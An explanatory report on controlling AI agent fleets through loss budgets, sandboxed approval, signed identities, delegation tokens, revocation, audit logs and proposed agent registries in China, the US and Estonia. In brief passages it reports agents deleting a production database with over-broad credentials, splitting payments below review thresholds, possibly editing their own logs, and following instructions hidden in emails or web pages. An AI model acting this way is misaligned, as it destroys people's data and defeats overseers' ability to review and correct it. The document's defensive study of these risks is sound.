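A rule applied to each action separately will miss harm that builds up from many small ones. Suppose the 300 duplicate refunds from the complaints backlog averaged $60. Hardly any $60 refund is worth a $10 review, but together they cost $18,000. A single payment of that amount with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm would have justified a review. An agent can also stay below a review threshold by splitting a large payment into small ones, whether or not anyone intended it.

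*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. A supplier's price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, it reached 48 times the limit.

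Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared budget for loss. Before an order goes ahead, software outside the agent cautiously estimates how much money the company could not recover if the order were a mistake. It charges that amount to the budgets of the agent, its workflow, and the company. In the simulation, the charge was 52% of the order's value, so a typical $15,000 order used $7,800, and the company's budget covered 32 such orders. If any budget is too low, the software refuses the order or refers it to a person, who decides whether to release more. With accurate charges, the company stayed within its limit in every run.

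The budget also interfered with useful work. It let through only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted, and once it ran out, even routine orders had to wait for the next period. Giving each workflow its own budget reduced the disruption, raising the share of work that other workflows could complete when one misbehaved from 48% to 89%. Halting the fleet once losses reached the limit was less reliable. When reports of losses arrived late, the losses had already reached 2.2 times the limit.

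Whether a budget catches an error also depends on what it counts. Suppose the refund agents in the example normally pay 5,000 refunds a day, worth $300,000 in total. The 300 duplicates would add 6%, which could fall well within a daily limit, but the rule of one refund per order would have caught them. A limit on a shared target, such as an order, a customer's account or a database, applies no matter which agent acts, so dividing the work among subagents doesn't get around it.

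Some combinations of actions have no obvious amount to count. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading from a sensitive source and another later writing related information into a different application. Each step may look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer needs the record of the whole task, including what each subagent did, to see the problem.

People appear to engage more when they review plans than when they review individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of them may prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they detect problems, but they are evidently reading the plans. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations could require approval for an agent's plans, since nobody can assess before deployment everything a general-purpose agent might do. The approval should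 include limits that software can enforce, such as which accounts the agent may change and how much it may spend, because the agent may depart from its plan.

### When nobody knows how severe an action is

All of these methods require someone to estimate how much harm an action could do, which may not be clear from the action alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, where a project file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and its history. People also disagree about which actions need permission. Pochampally's three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of 156 scenarios.

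Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that runs an agent's command in an isolated workspace before anyone approves it. Caper saves the workspace's state first, then reports what the command changed. An approver decides whether to keep the result or restore the saved state. The researchers tested Caper on tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. The approver was an AI model, but a person could use the same report. The method doesn't work for payments or emails, because nobody can undo them after a trial run.

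A deployer can limit the loss from some actions without predicting it. Nobody at PocketOS could have known that the agent would delete the database. But the agent's access token had broad permissions, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Someone who rated severity by what the token allowed, rather than by what the agent was likely to do, would have found the danger in advance. The company could then have restricted the token or kept a backup elsewhere.

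The estimates can also be rough. With a $10 review and a 70% detection rate, a $50,000 action is worth reviewing unless the chance of harm is below about 1 in 3,500. Near that break-even point, wrongly reviewing or skipping an action costs only a few dollars on average. Large underestimates are more dangerous. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charges at half their proper level, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs while its accounts still showed money left. Charges that were too high blocked useful orders, an error people would notice and could correct.

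A deployer should rate an unfamiliar kind of action as severe and lower the rating as reviewers learn more about it. Reviewers will see many harmless cases at first, so a team that can review only 300 cases a day has to introduce new kinds of work slowly, even if it could start agents on all of them in an afternoon.

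## Giving agents identities that lead back to a responsible person

A payment limit or a loss budget works only if the payment system can identify which agent is requesting a payment and on whose authority. If all 500 refund agents in the example share one password, software can't charge a refund to the right budget, and nobody can find out later which agent paid the wrong customer. An agent identity is a verifiable identifier that links an agent's actions to that agent and to whoever is responsible for it.

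An agent's identity should let other systems tell it apart from other agents, check who authorised it, and hold it to what that person allowed. Someone must also be able to withdraw that authority. A name in a log does little of this, because any program can send the same name. Much of the current discussion goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which describes three ways to cheat: altering an identity on its way to the recipient, forging one in a deployer's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration. Digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, expose forgery. To stop someone from attaching a genuine identity to a different agent, the deployer must also bind the identity to what the original agent sends.

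### What the identifier names

The phrase "this agent" could refer to several things, and their numbers in the example differ enormously.

| The identifier names | Number in the example | What it helps people do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | 1 | Find the organisation to complain to | Which of its agents acted |
| The model | 1 to 4 | Compare behaviour across companies that use it | The tools and permissions the deployer chose |
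| The design | 4 | Withdraw every copy of a faulty design | Which copy acted |
| The running agent | 2,000 at a time | Isolate one that an attacker has hijacked | Which instruction it was following |
| The session | 2,000 a day, if agents restart nightly | See what the agent had read before it acted | Which of the session's tasks the action belonged to |
| The task | 40,000 a day | Find the instruction behind an action | Patterns across tasks |

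Chan and colleagues attach the identifier to an instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's session. They do this because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if the users give different instructions or an attacker gets into one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents and compares an instance to a running program, which an operating system tracks by number so it can limit or stop that program alone.

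A deployer can record several of these levels at once. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance, and a deployer could add a third for the task. The choice of level matters more when someone has to withdraw authority. If an attacker has hijacked one refund agent, the supervisor should cut off only that one and leave the other 499 working. If the design is at fault, the supervisor has to cut off all 500 at once.

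### Copies, restarts and updates

A deployer can copy an agent, restore it from a saved state, or replace its model, so an agent's identity is less stable than a person's. Chan and colleagues propose rules for such cases. A restored instance keeps its identifier, because its history still helps explain what it does. If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original. When the underlying model changes, the system part of the identifier changes. If someone trains a version further, the result gets its own system identifier, linked to the version it came from.

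Under these rules, a model update gives all the example agents that use it new system identifiers, although the same people still answer for them. This is useful because earlier test results may no longer apply, but it works only if the records are accurate. Chan and colleagues found in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

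The links can also be missing when a user copies the contents of one session into another by hand, or combines two agents in software that the deployer never sees. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that deployers might have to compare what users type in different sessions to catch this, and would reserve such comparisons for high-stakes work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has left open whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or should last only as long as a task. It raises the question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February. For the example fleet, a sensible answer is to keep the accountable person and the design stable and let everything below them expire.

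### How authority passes from a person to a subagent

A delegation chain is a record of each grant of authority, in order, from a person through agents to subagents. Suppose the operations manager in the example is called Ruth Hale, and the employee in the complaints department who asks for the backlog to be cleared is called Peter Lund. A chain for that job could work as follows.

1. Hale logs in and approves what the refund design may do, which is to pay refunds of up to $200 each.
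2. Lund logs in with his own account and tells the agents to clear the backlog. An authorisation server, the software that issues credentials, confirms that he may use the refund agents and opens a numbered grant that expires at 6 a.m.
3. Each agent on the job gets a token, a small signed file that it presents to other systems. The token lists the agent, Lund, the grant, the permitted actions and the one system that should accept it. It lasts five minutes, and the agent can renew it while the grant is open.
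4. Agent 417 starts a subagent for one customer and exchanges its own token for a narrower one, which allows a refund of up to $60 on order 88213 and nothing else.
5. The subagent signs its payment request with a secret key that no other agent has. The payment system checks the token's issuer, limits and expiry date, checks the signature, pays the refund and logs the details.
6. If Hale or the night supervisor cancels the grant, the authorisation server stops renewing every token under it, so the agents and their subagents lose access within five minutes.

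Each step can only reduce the authority. If an attacker tricks the subagent, the most the subagent can do with its token is refund $60 on one order. The harness should keep the secret key and do the signing, because if the model could read the key, a malicious web page might cause it to paste the key into a message.

Cancelling a parent agent's authority does not always end its subagents' authority. It does in step 6, because every token belongs to the same grant and expires quickly. But if agent 417 had given its subagent a separate password for the payment system, the subagent could have kept paying refunds after the grant was cancelled. A deployer should therefore make sure that no subagent's credential outlasts its parent's, and test this by cancelling a grant while subagents are working.

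### Tracing a duplicate refund

The morning after the backlog job, a customer calls to say she received $60 twice. Staff look up her order and trace the second payment.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payment log | 03:12, $60 for order 88213, signed by subagent 417-3 |
| Delegation chain | Subagent 417-3, started by agent 417, under grant 5512 |
| Grant | Opened by Peter Lund at 17:40 to "clear the backlog" |
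| Design | Refund design, version 12, approved by Ruth Hale |
| Written assignment | Accountable person for all refund agents: Ruth Hale |

The first payment, at 01:50, came from agent 392 under the same grant. The staff can see that two agents worked through the same list without knowing about each other. If the agents had shared a login, the two payments might have looked like one agent retrying after an error. The staff then search grant 5512 for orders with two payments and find the other 299 customers.

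The chain leads to Lund, who gave the instruction, and to Hale, because somebody wrote her name into the assignment before the fleet started. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that every agent should have at least one human who can answer for it, and notes that managers and the company may share responsibility. The customer doesn't need to see these names. An identity can lead to a person without being public, just as only people with access to the register can trace a number plate to a driver.

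Links between an agent and its subagents matter more when different companies deploy the subagents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several subagents with different deployers to make scam calls. If the telephone company records each caller's identifier and its link to the original agent, police can trace the calls back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers could just save time. A scammer would also avoid any deployer that issues identifiers, unless telephone companies refused calls from agents without one.

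### Building on OAuth

Deployers can build much of this chain with OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password. A 2020 extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, covers step 4, in which an agent exchanges one token for another. It distinguishes delegation, where the new token names both Lund and the agent acting for him, from impersonation, where the token makes the agent look exactly like Lund and leaves no record that an agent was involved.

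The extension can record a whole chain of agents, but the receiving system is supposed to base its decision on the latest one and treat earlier ones only as information. The extension also lets implementations differ on whether revoking the first token cancels those exchanged for it. A deployer that buys software described as supporting OAuth should ask the vendor about this, because software can follow the standard and still leave subagents with access after their parent has lost it.

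Older OAuth permissions, such as access to "payments" in general, are often too broad for agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points to two newer specifications. Rich Authorization Requests allow a permission as narrow as one refund on one order. Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry the details of the original request from step to step so that authority shrinks each time.

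Narrow permissions are hard to write for an agent whose steps nobody knows in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to give such an agent the least access it needs but don't propose an answer. The refund agents are an easy case because they do one job. A general office assistant might need the calendar, the contracts folder and the payroll system in one afternoon. Its deployer can grant all three at the start or have it request each one as needed, but those requests bring back the approval prompts that people stop reading.

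NIST's project is at an early stage. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST plans to demonstrate a working system. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series, followed in October. NIST is still inviting comments on the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The most closely related finished work is a set of guidelines on protecting access tokens, which NIST (2026) finalised in September. They cover how cloud providers and government agencies should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

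The NIST project will also start with agents inside a single enterprise and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. That is a reasonable place to begin, since the deployer controls both the agents and most of the systems they use, but it does little to help an online shop find out whose agent is placing an order.

### Tying identities to hardware

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a way to address that wider problem. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which the draft lists as an existing implementation, so he has a stake in the idea. The draft's intended status changed from proposed standard to experiment between the April and October versions.

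Drake wants to make fake identities expensive. Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified and nobody can copy out. To enrol an agent at the highest level, a registrar sends the chip a challenge that only the genuine chip can answer. A central registry then refuses the enrolment if the chip has ever backed another identity. A physical security token, such as a USB key, works similarly. Creating a thousand identities at these levels therefore takes a thousand devices.

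Requiring a $50 security token for each of the 1.5 million registrations on Moltbook, the social network for agents, would have cost $75 million, or about $4,400 per owner. But a criminal who has taken over thousands of other people's computers might still be able to use the chips in those computers for free.

The protection applies only at the top two of five levels. A cloud provider can create virtual security chips in software, so Drake does not claim that identities based on them are scarce. At the lowest level, an agent needs only a key it generated itself. Many honest fleets run in the cloud and would qualify only for the lower levels, so a shop that accepts only the top two would turn away much legitimate business.

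Hardware anchors also don't suit agents that run for only minutes. A device can never back a second identity, even when the first is no longer in use, so a deployer that starts 28,800 five-minute agents a day would spend $1.44 million a day on $50 hardware tokens. In practice, the anchored identity would have to belong to something lasting, such as a computer or a long-running agent, and short-lived subagents would get their authority from it through delegation tokens.

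A more serious limitation is that Drake's registry doesn't record who answers for an agent. The October version forbids the registry from including the operator's contact details in an agent's record, and it allows for a human operator but doesn't require one. Other services may link an identity to a company, but the draft doesn't define how. Only the agent's own key can retire an identity, although any shop or bank may refuse to deal with the agent. Drake wants to prevent a registry from erasing an agent's history or reassigning its identity, which is a fair concern. But a deployer that has lost control of an agent's key can't retire the identity, so it needs a separate way to withdraw the agent's access.

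### Issuing identities by the million

Websites already receive identities on a far larger scale than the example fleet needs. A web certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine site for an address. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, said in late 2025 that it often issued ten million a day. Having a person vet each application for six minutes would take a million hours of work a day, or about 167,000 people working six hours each.

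Let's Encrypt needs no such workforce because it checks only whether the applicant controls the web address. For example, it can give the applicant a code to publish at that address and then look for it there. Software does this in seconds and renews the certificate before it expires. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run agents on their own computers, though they leave the details open.

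An authorisation server can check agents in the same way. Before it issues a token, it confirms that the request comes from an approved design running on the deployer's machines under a grant that is still open. If each of the 2,000 agents renews a token every five minutes, the server issues 576,000 a day, or about seven a second, which ordinary software can handle easily.

People then vet the things that change slowly, such as the agents' designs. Spending six minutes on each of the 2,000 agents would take the five people 200 hours, nearly a week of their combined time, and they would have to start again whenever the agents restarted. Vetting the four designs for six hours each takes 24 hours, less than one day of the team's time, and doesn't need repeating until a design or its model changes. The team also has to decide which employees may instruct the agents, and most companies can use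 their existing staff accounts for this.

### What fails first

Shared credentials and agents that use a person's own login fail first, because even with only two agents, the records no longer show who acted. NIST says in *Back to the Future* that giving agents one's own credentials has quickly become common. If Lund had given the refund agents his password, the payment log would show that Peter Lund made hundreds of refunds between midnight and six. He would have trouble proving that he hadn't made them, and the company could not cut off the agents without locking him out too. Agents that run on an employee's own computer often have this problem even if nobody shared a password, because they act through the account of whoever is logged in.

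An agent may even ask the user for a password in the middle of a task. NIST notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature for requesting more information from the user, with a warning against using it for sensitive information. Deployers can't rely on a warning, so they should make the safe method at least as easy as sharing a password, for example by automatically giving every new agent its own account.

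Revocation is the next weak point. Many services accept a token after checking its signature and expiry date, without asking the authorisation server whether somebody has cancelled it. An agent can therefore keep using a cancelled token until it expires. The 500 refund agents finish about seven tasks a minute, so a token's lifetime determines how much they can do after Hale cancels the grant.

| Token lifetime | Tokens issued to the refund agents per day | Refund tasks they could still finish after cancellation |
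|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 144,000 | Up to 35 |
| 1 hour | 12,000 | Up to 417 |
| 24 hours | 500 | Up to 10,000 |
| No expiry | None after the first 500 | No limit until someone changes the keys |

Drake suggests a five-minute lifetime as a starting point. Web certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, though much more slowly. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days by 2029, partly because browsers often fail to detect when an issuer has revoked a certificate.

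Even five minutes is too long for some actions. The PocketOS database, for example, was deleted in nine seconds. For payments and deletions, the receiving system can check with the authorisation server each time that the grant is still open, but an outage of that server then stops all such work. If only refunds needed live checks, the other 1,500 agents could keep working during an outage until their tokens expired. An agent that loses its credentials keeps running, so it has to be stopped separately.

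Tokens can also be stolen. Anyone who finds a copy of an ordinary token can use it, and NIST warns that people leave tokens in configuration files and logs. A token tied to a secret key is useless without that key. Tying tokens to keys and having them expire after five minutes makes most leaked tokens harmless by the time anyone reads the log.

The logs need little storage. If each of the 40,000 daily tasks takes 40 actions and each signed entry takes two kilobytes, the fleet adds 3.2 gigabytes a day. Six months of entries, the minimum that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, come to about 590 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. Full task records for the same period would take about 6.6 terabytes if each task averaged 227,000 tokens of text, as in Anthropic's DNA search, and would still fit on one large disk.

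Keeping the logs trustworthy and complete is harder. An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence, so the systems that receive its requests should write the entries and store them where no agent can change them. Records outside the company may also be incomplete. If a payment provider records only the company's account number, nobody there can tell which agent made a payment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, so early adopters will get most of the benefit within their own organisations.

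### A valid identity does not show good conduct

An identity shows who answers for an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent behaved well. In the refund case, all the tokens were valid and all the signatures were genuine, but the agents still paid 300 customers twice. In the April version of his draft, Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department." Web certificates have the same limitation. A fraudster who controls a web address can get a certificate for it, and the browser will correctly confirm that the customer has reached the fraudster's site.

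*Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats certification, meaning an assurance about how an agent behaves or what safeguards it has, separately from identity. It cites the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Because the seal was easy to get, it was most attractive to the sites with the most to hide. An agent with many certificates might likewise deserve more suspicion, unless the certifiers publish what they tested and withdraw certificates when the agent changes.

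A signature also can't show why an agent acted. If an attacker hides an instruction in a customer's email and the agent follows it, the payment carries the agent's genuine signature and leads back to Hale, just as an ordinary mistake would. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also pass off their own agent as somebody else's, and that investigators who rely too heavily on identifiers may accuse innocent users, so they advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. Somebody still has to read the task record to learn whether the agent made a mistake, followed a bad instruction or was tricked.

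## Choosing what to register: agents, deployments or companies

When an agent from an unfamiliar company places an order with a shop, the shop can't search that company's logs to find out who is responsible. The shop needs a registry, a maintained list that links agents, deployments or companies to responsible parties. A deployment here means one agent design that one deployer uses for one purpose, however many copies are running. Governments in the United States, Estonia and China are working on lists or identity schemes for agents, but they differ on what each entry should represent.

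Suppose the company in the example replaces all 2,000 of its agents every hour. If a registry lists each agent, this team of five creates 48,000 entries a day, or 17.5 million a year. If the registry lists deployments, the company needs four entries, which change only when the company changes a design. If the registry lists deployers, the company needs one entry, which could last for years.

Computers could easily store the 48,000 daily entries, and Let's Encrypt already issues far more web certificates than that every day. But vetting each day's entries at six minutes apiece would take 4,800 hours, or 800 people working six hours each. If nobody vets them, the registry holds only what the deployer's software sent, which the deployer already has in its logs.

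### A code for every agent

Vehicle registers list every car separately and work well with hundreds of millions of entries. A car stays on the road for a decade or more, costs little to register compared with its price, and carries a plate that any witness can read. A manufacturer that finds a fault can also use the register to write to current owners before an accident happens, but a letter about an agent that runs for an hour would arrive after the agent had stopped.

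China's scheme comes closest to giving agents number plates. On 26 June 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation released the country's first national standard on connecting agents. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the standard is meant to unify identity management for all AI agents, and that one of its seven parts covers identity codes. Tracing agents is only one of its purposes, since Chinese state television also promoted it as a way for companies to build agents from standard components and cut their costs. The workload depends on what counts as an agent. One code per product would be manageable, but one per running copy would mean 48,000 new codes a day for the example fleet.

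American officials want something similar within government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports an August speech by Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies. Cossa said security staff used to give users and devices as little access as possible, but now give an agent everything it needs to work independently. He thinks this can succeed only with a common identity system, which the agencies do not yet have. His office planned to start pilots in the autumn.

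PYMNTS compares what Cossa wants to a digital birth certificate. Such a certificate would suit an agent that works on a sensitive network for months, but for a subagent that runs for five minutes, an entry in its parent agent's log would serve the same purpose.

### Listing the companies behind the agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would register companies instead. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the official record in the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

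The bill is mainly about competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users send an agent of their choice to shop, post or manage an account for them. The June discussion draft from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out how registration would work:

1. A provider, meaning anyone who operates or offers such agents, registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC may let providers register by attesting that they meet the terms.
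2. The FTC, or an independent certification body that it recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. The provider's agents must protect users' data, act with ordinary care and keep real-time records of what they do. They may not pass a user's authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.
4. The FTC can deregister a provider that breaks these duties, and platforms can refuse agents whose provider has not registered.

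*AI AGENT Act*, a summary from Senator Warner's office, describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". But the draft registers providers, so Meta would need only one entry for the millions of agents it runs for consumers. The FTC's 180-day deadline for evaluations makes sense only for something that lasts, such as a company. If the FTC evaluated each agent in a fleet that changes every hour, most of the agents would have stopped running months before the deadline.

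Even a registry of providers could become very large, because the draft also counts a user who runs an agent on their own behalf as a provider. If ten million people ran agents on their own computers, the FTC or its certification bodies would have to evaluate ten million registrations. At six minutes each, that would take a million hours. Finishing within 180 days would require more than 900 people working six hours a day, including weekends.

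A company's name may also fail to identify the people behind it. Until 2024 Companies House, the British company register, had little power to check what people filed, and anyone could set up a company online for £12. The register accumulated invented directors and false addresses. Parliament has since given Companies House the power to query and reject filings, and the agency has begun verifying directors' identities. Warner's certification bodies could make similar checks on providers, but self-attestation alone would leave a register open to the same false filings.

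A name in the registry also doesn't settle who pays for losses when an agent exceeds its authority. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in its analysis that the bill does not divide these losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers. If an agent books a far more expensive hotel than its user wanted, the user can look up whom to complain to in the registry, but still has to rely on other law to get the money back.

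Argentina is drafting laws to register businesses made up of agents as "non-human corporations", without requiring an ID for each agent, according to CPO Magazine. Unless each registration also names a human, an investigator could trace an agent to a registered company and find nobody to answer questions.

### Keeping the list of agents in-house

Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, each organisation would keep its own list of individual agents. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 9 September 2026, and it faces the same January deadline. It directs NIST to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the bill's call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and reports that the standards should also cover tamper-proof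 logs.

*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Gottheimer's office, adds that organisations should verify who built and who operates each agent, rather than accept "just a vendor's word", and be able to cut off its access at any time. The bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while other organisations would get guidance. Its supporters include network security companies that could profit from selling agent inventories.

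An inventory of this kind can easily handle 48,000 new agents a day, because software updates it and nobody outside the company has to process the entries. The supervisor sees the 2,000 agents running now, and the software keeps records of those that have stopped.

Finding agents that nobody reported is harder. Gottheimer's office notes that employees can start agents themselves and that vendors can embed them in software, often without the organisation's knowledge. An inventory that depends on people filling in a form will miss these agents. The team in the example could instead compare its list with the programs using AI models on the company's network. If it finds 2,140 agents running and only 2,000 on the list, it would need to account for the other 140.

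A deployer also has a motive to alter its inventory after something goes wrong. It could send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the inventory every hour. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the file does, so an investigator could later tell whether the company had edited its list. The outside body would receive 24 codes a day instead of 48,000 entries, and would learn nothing about the agents until it had a reason to ask for the inventory. The fingerprints would not reveal an agent that the company had never listed.

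### One code for each person

Estonia has narrowed its plan for registering AI agents since announcing it. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed "AI ID codes" that would let AI act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that by October the draft would let only individuals register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how this worked before going further. Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November. Parliament still has to pass it.

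*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gives the clearest reasoning for a single code per person. Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and state registers all use to identify them. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own code, with permissions the company has given her. An agent has no code, so it logs in as its owner and the tax office can't tell the two apart.

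Under the design Ilves describes, the owner would get a second code, probably starting with 9, and attach permissions to it. A person may run dozens of agents in a day and often change the software, but all the agents would act under the same code. The register would have at most one entry per resident, or about 1.4 million in total, however many agents Estonians ran. If the final law ties the code to one agent instead, owners will have to update the register whenever they switch software.

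Economy minister Liina Vahtras says people already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy flights, and sometimes give them credit card details. She thinks such risks call for state regulation. She also says the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, without giving agents identities of their own.

The government allowed only 12 days for consultation on the draft, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised the draft. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments calling it incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous, and urged ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, although the State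 Chancellery had.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, argues that registration alone does not make an agent secure. The agent must also be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. If its credentials are weaker and its owner gives it broad authority, an attacker will target the agent instead of the card, leaving the owner less safe than before.

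Ilves would probably accept much of this. He calls the personal code "an address, not a lock", because it appears on invoices and class lists and a thief who knows it gains nothing. So an agent proves nothing by quoting a code, and services need another way to check the agent. Estonia is still working on that. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project, running until April 2028, on how public services can verify an agent's authority and trace its actions to responsible people. If the law takes effect much earlier, people may hold codes that few services can check.

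Starting with individuals limits the damage if the design is wrong, but it leaves out companies, which run the largest fleets. The company in the example could not register. If its operations manager, Ruth Hale, used her personal code instead, the register would connect her to all 2,000 agents, although she answers for only the 500 that handle refunds. She could then take the blame for her director's staffing and design decisions.

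### People who will not register

A fraudster has good reason to stay off a register. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police never identified a culprit. Britain began requiring drone operators to register the following year, but police can't use the registration number on a drone they can't find. The United States now requires most registered drones to broadcast an identity while flying, although a determined attacker can build one that doesn't.

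Registration has more effect when others refuse to deal with anyone unregistered, as Warner's draft bill would allow large platforms to do. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not cover an agent that takes control of a user's browser and visits a site as the user. The site's operator may be unable to tell that such a visitor is an agent, and so could not turn it away for being unregistered. An agent registry will therefore be most useful for tracing honest deployers whose agents make mistakes, like the company that refunded 300 customers twice.

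### Privacy, cost and unused entries

A register can also expose the people on it. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her home address from California's vehicle records. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994. An agent registry could reveal more than an address. If every service logs the same registration code for a person's agent, anyone who combines the logs can see which flights the agent booked, which medicines it ordered and which doctors it contacted.

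Some critics would register only the agents of companies and governments, and reveal who owns a personal agent only if a court orders it. Estonia is starting with the owners of personal agents, whom these critics would exempt. But Estonian services already record the owner's personal code when an agent logs in as the owner, so the new agent code would add little beyond the fact that a machine acted. In a country without a shared personal code, an agent code would create a new way to connect a person's records, so the privacy objection is much stronger there.

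The risk of theft depends on what the register holds. A thief would have limited use for a list of companies, contact details and public keys, which can check an agent's signature but not produce one. If the register also stored agents' passwords or their owners' instructions, a single break-in could give an attacker control of thousands of agents. Neither is needed to identify a responsible party.

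Small developers have a reasonable complaint about cost. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, charges $5 to register a drone. At that price, registering every agent in the example fleet individually would cost $240,000 a day, while registering only the company would cost $5. The larger burden in Warner's draft is compliance. A person who runs one agent to do their own shopping would have the same record-keeping and data-protection duties as a company with millions of customers. Exempting people who run agents only for themselves would remove this burden and most of the ten million evaluations, but fraudsters would claim the exemption too. Platforms could limit how much exempt agents may buy or post.

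Registers also fill up with outdated entries. In 2010 the FAA estimated that about a third of its records on 357,000 aircraft were inaccurate. It replaced permanent registrations with ones that expire, so owners now have to confirm their details periodically. A per-agent registry would go out of date far faster. If nobody closed old entries, after a year only one in 8,760 of the example company's entries would belong to an agent that was still running. Automatic expiry would fix this, but the registry would need to keep the expired entries because investigators will often be looking for an agent that has already stopped. For companies, annual renewal would probably be enough.

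### After an incident and before one

Suppose one of a company's agents orders 4,000 chairs instead of 40 from a small furniture shop at 3 a.m. Each type of registry would help different people.

| What each entry lists | What the shop can find out afterwards | What it lets a supervisor do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Whom to call, if the order carried a registration number | Refuse orders from agents of unregistered companies |
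| A deployment | The company, the purpose of the agents and a named contact | Learn from a regulator or vendor that the design has a fault |
| A person | The owner, who may not be the one who decided to run the agent | Ask the owner to confirm a large order from a machine |
| A running agent, in a public registry | Which copy placed the order and when it ran | Very little, because the entries change every hour |
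| A running agent, in the deployer's inventory | Nothing directly, but the company can find the agent's record | See everything that is running and stop whatever is not on the list |

A company entry is nearly as useful to the shop as an entry for the exact agent, because only the company can cancel the order and explain what happened. Any public registry is of little use to the company's night supervisor, who needs the inventory. Deployment entries are most useful to a regulator. If a model turns out to mishandle numbers in orders, the regulator can use them to warn every company that uses the model for purchasing, much as a car manufacturer uses vehicle records for a recall.

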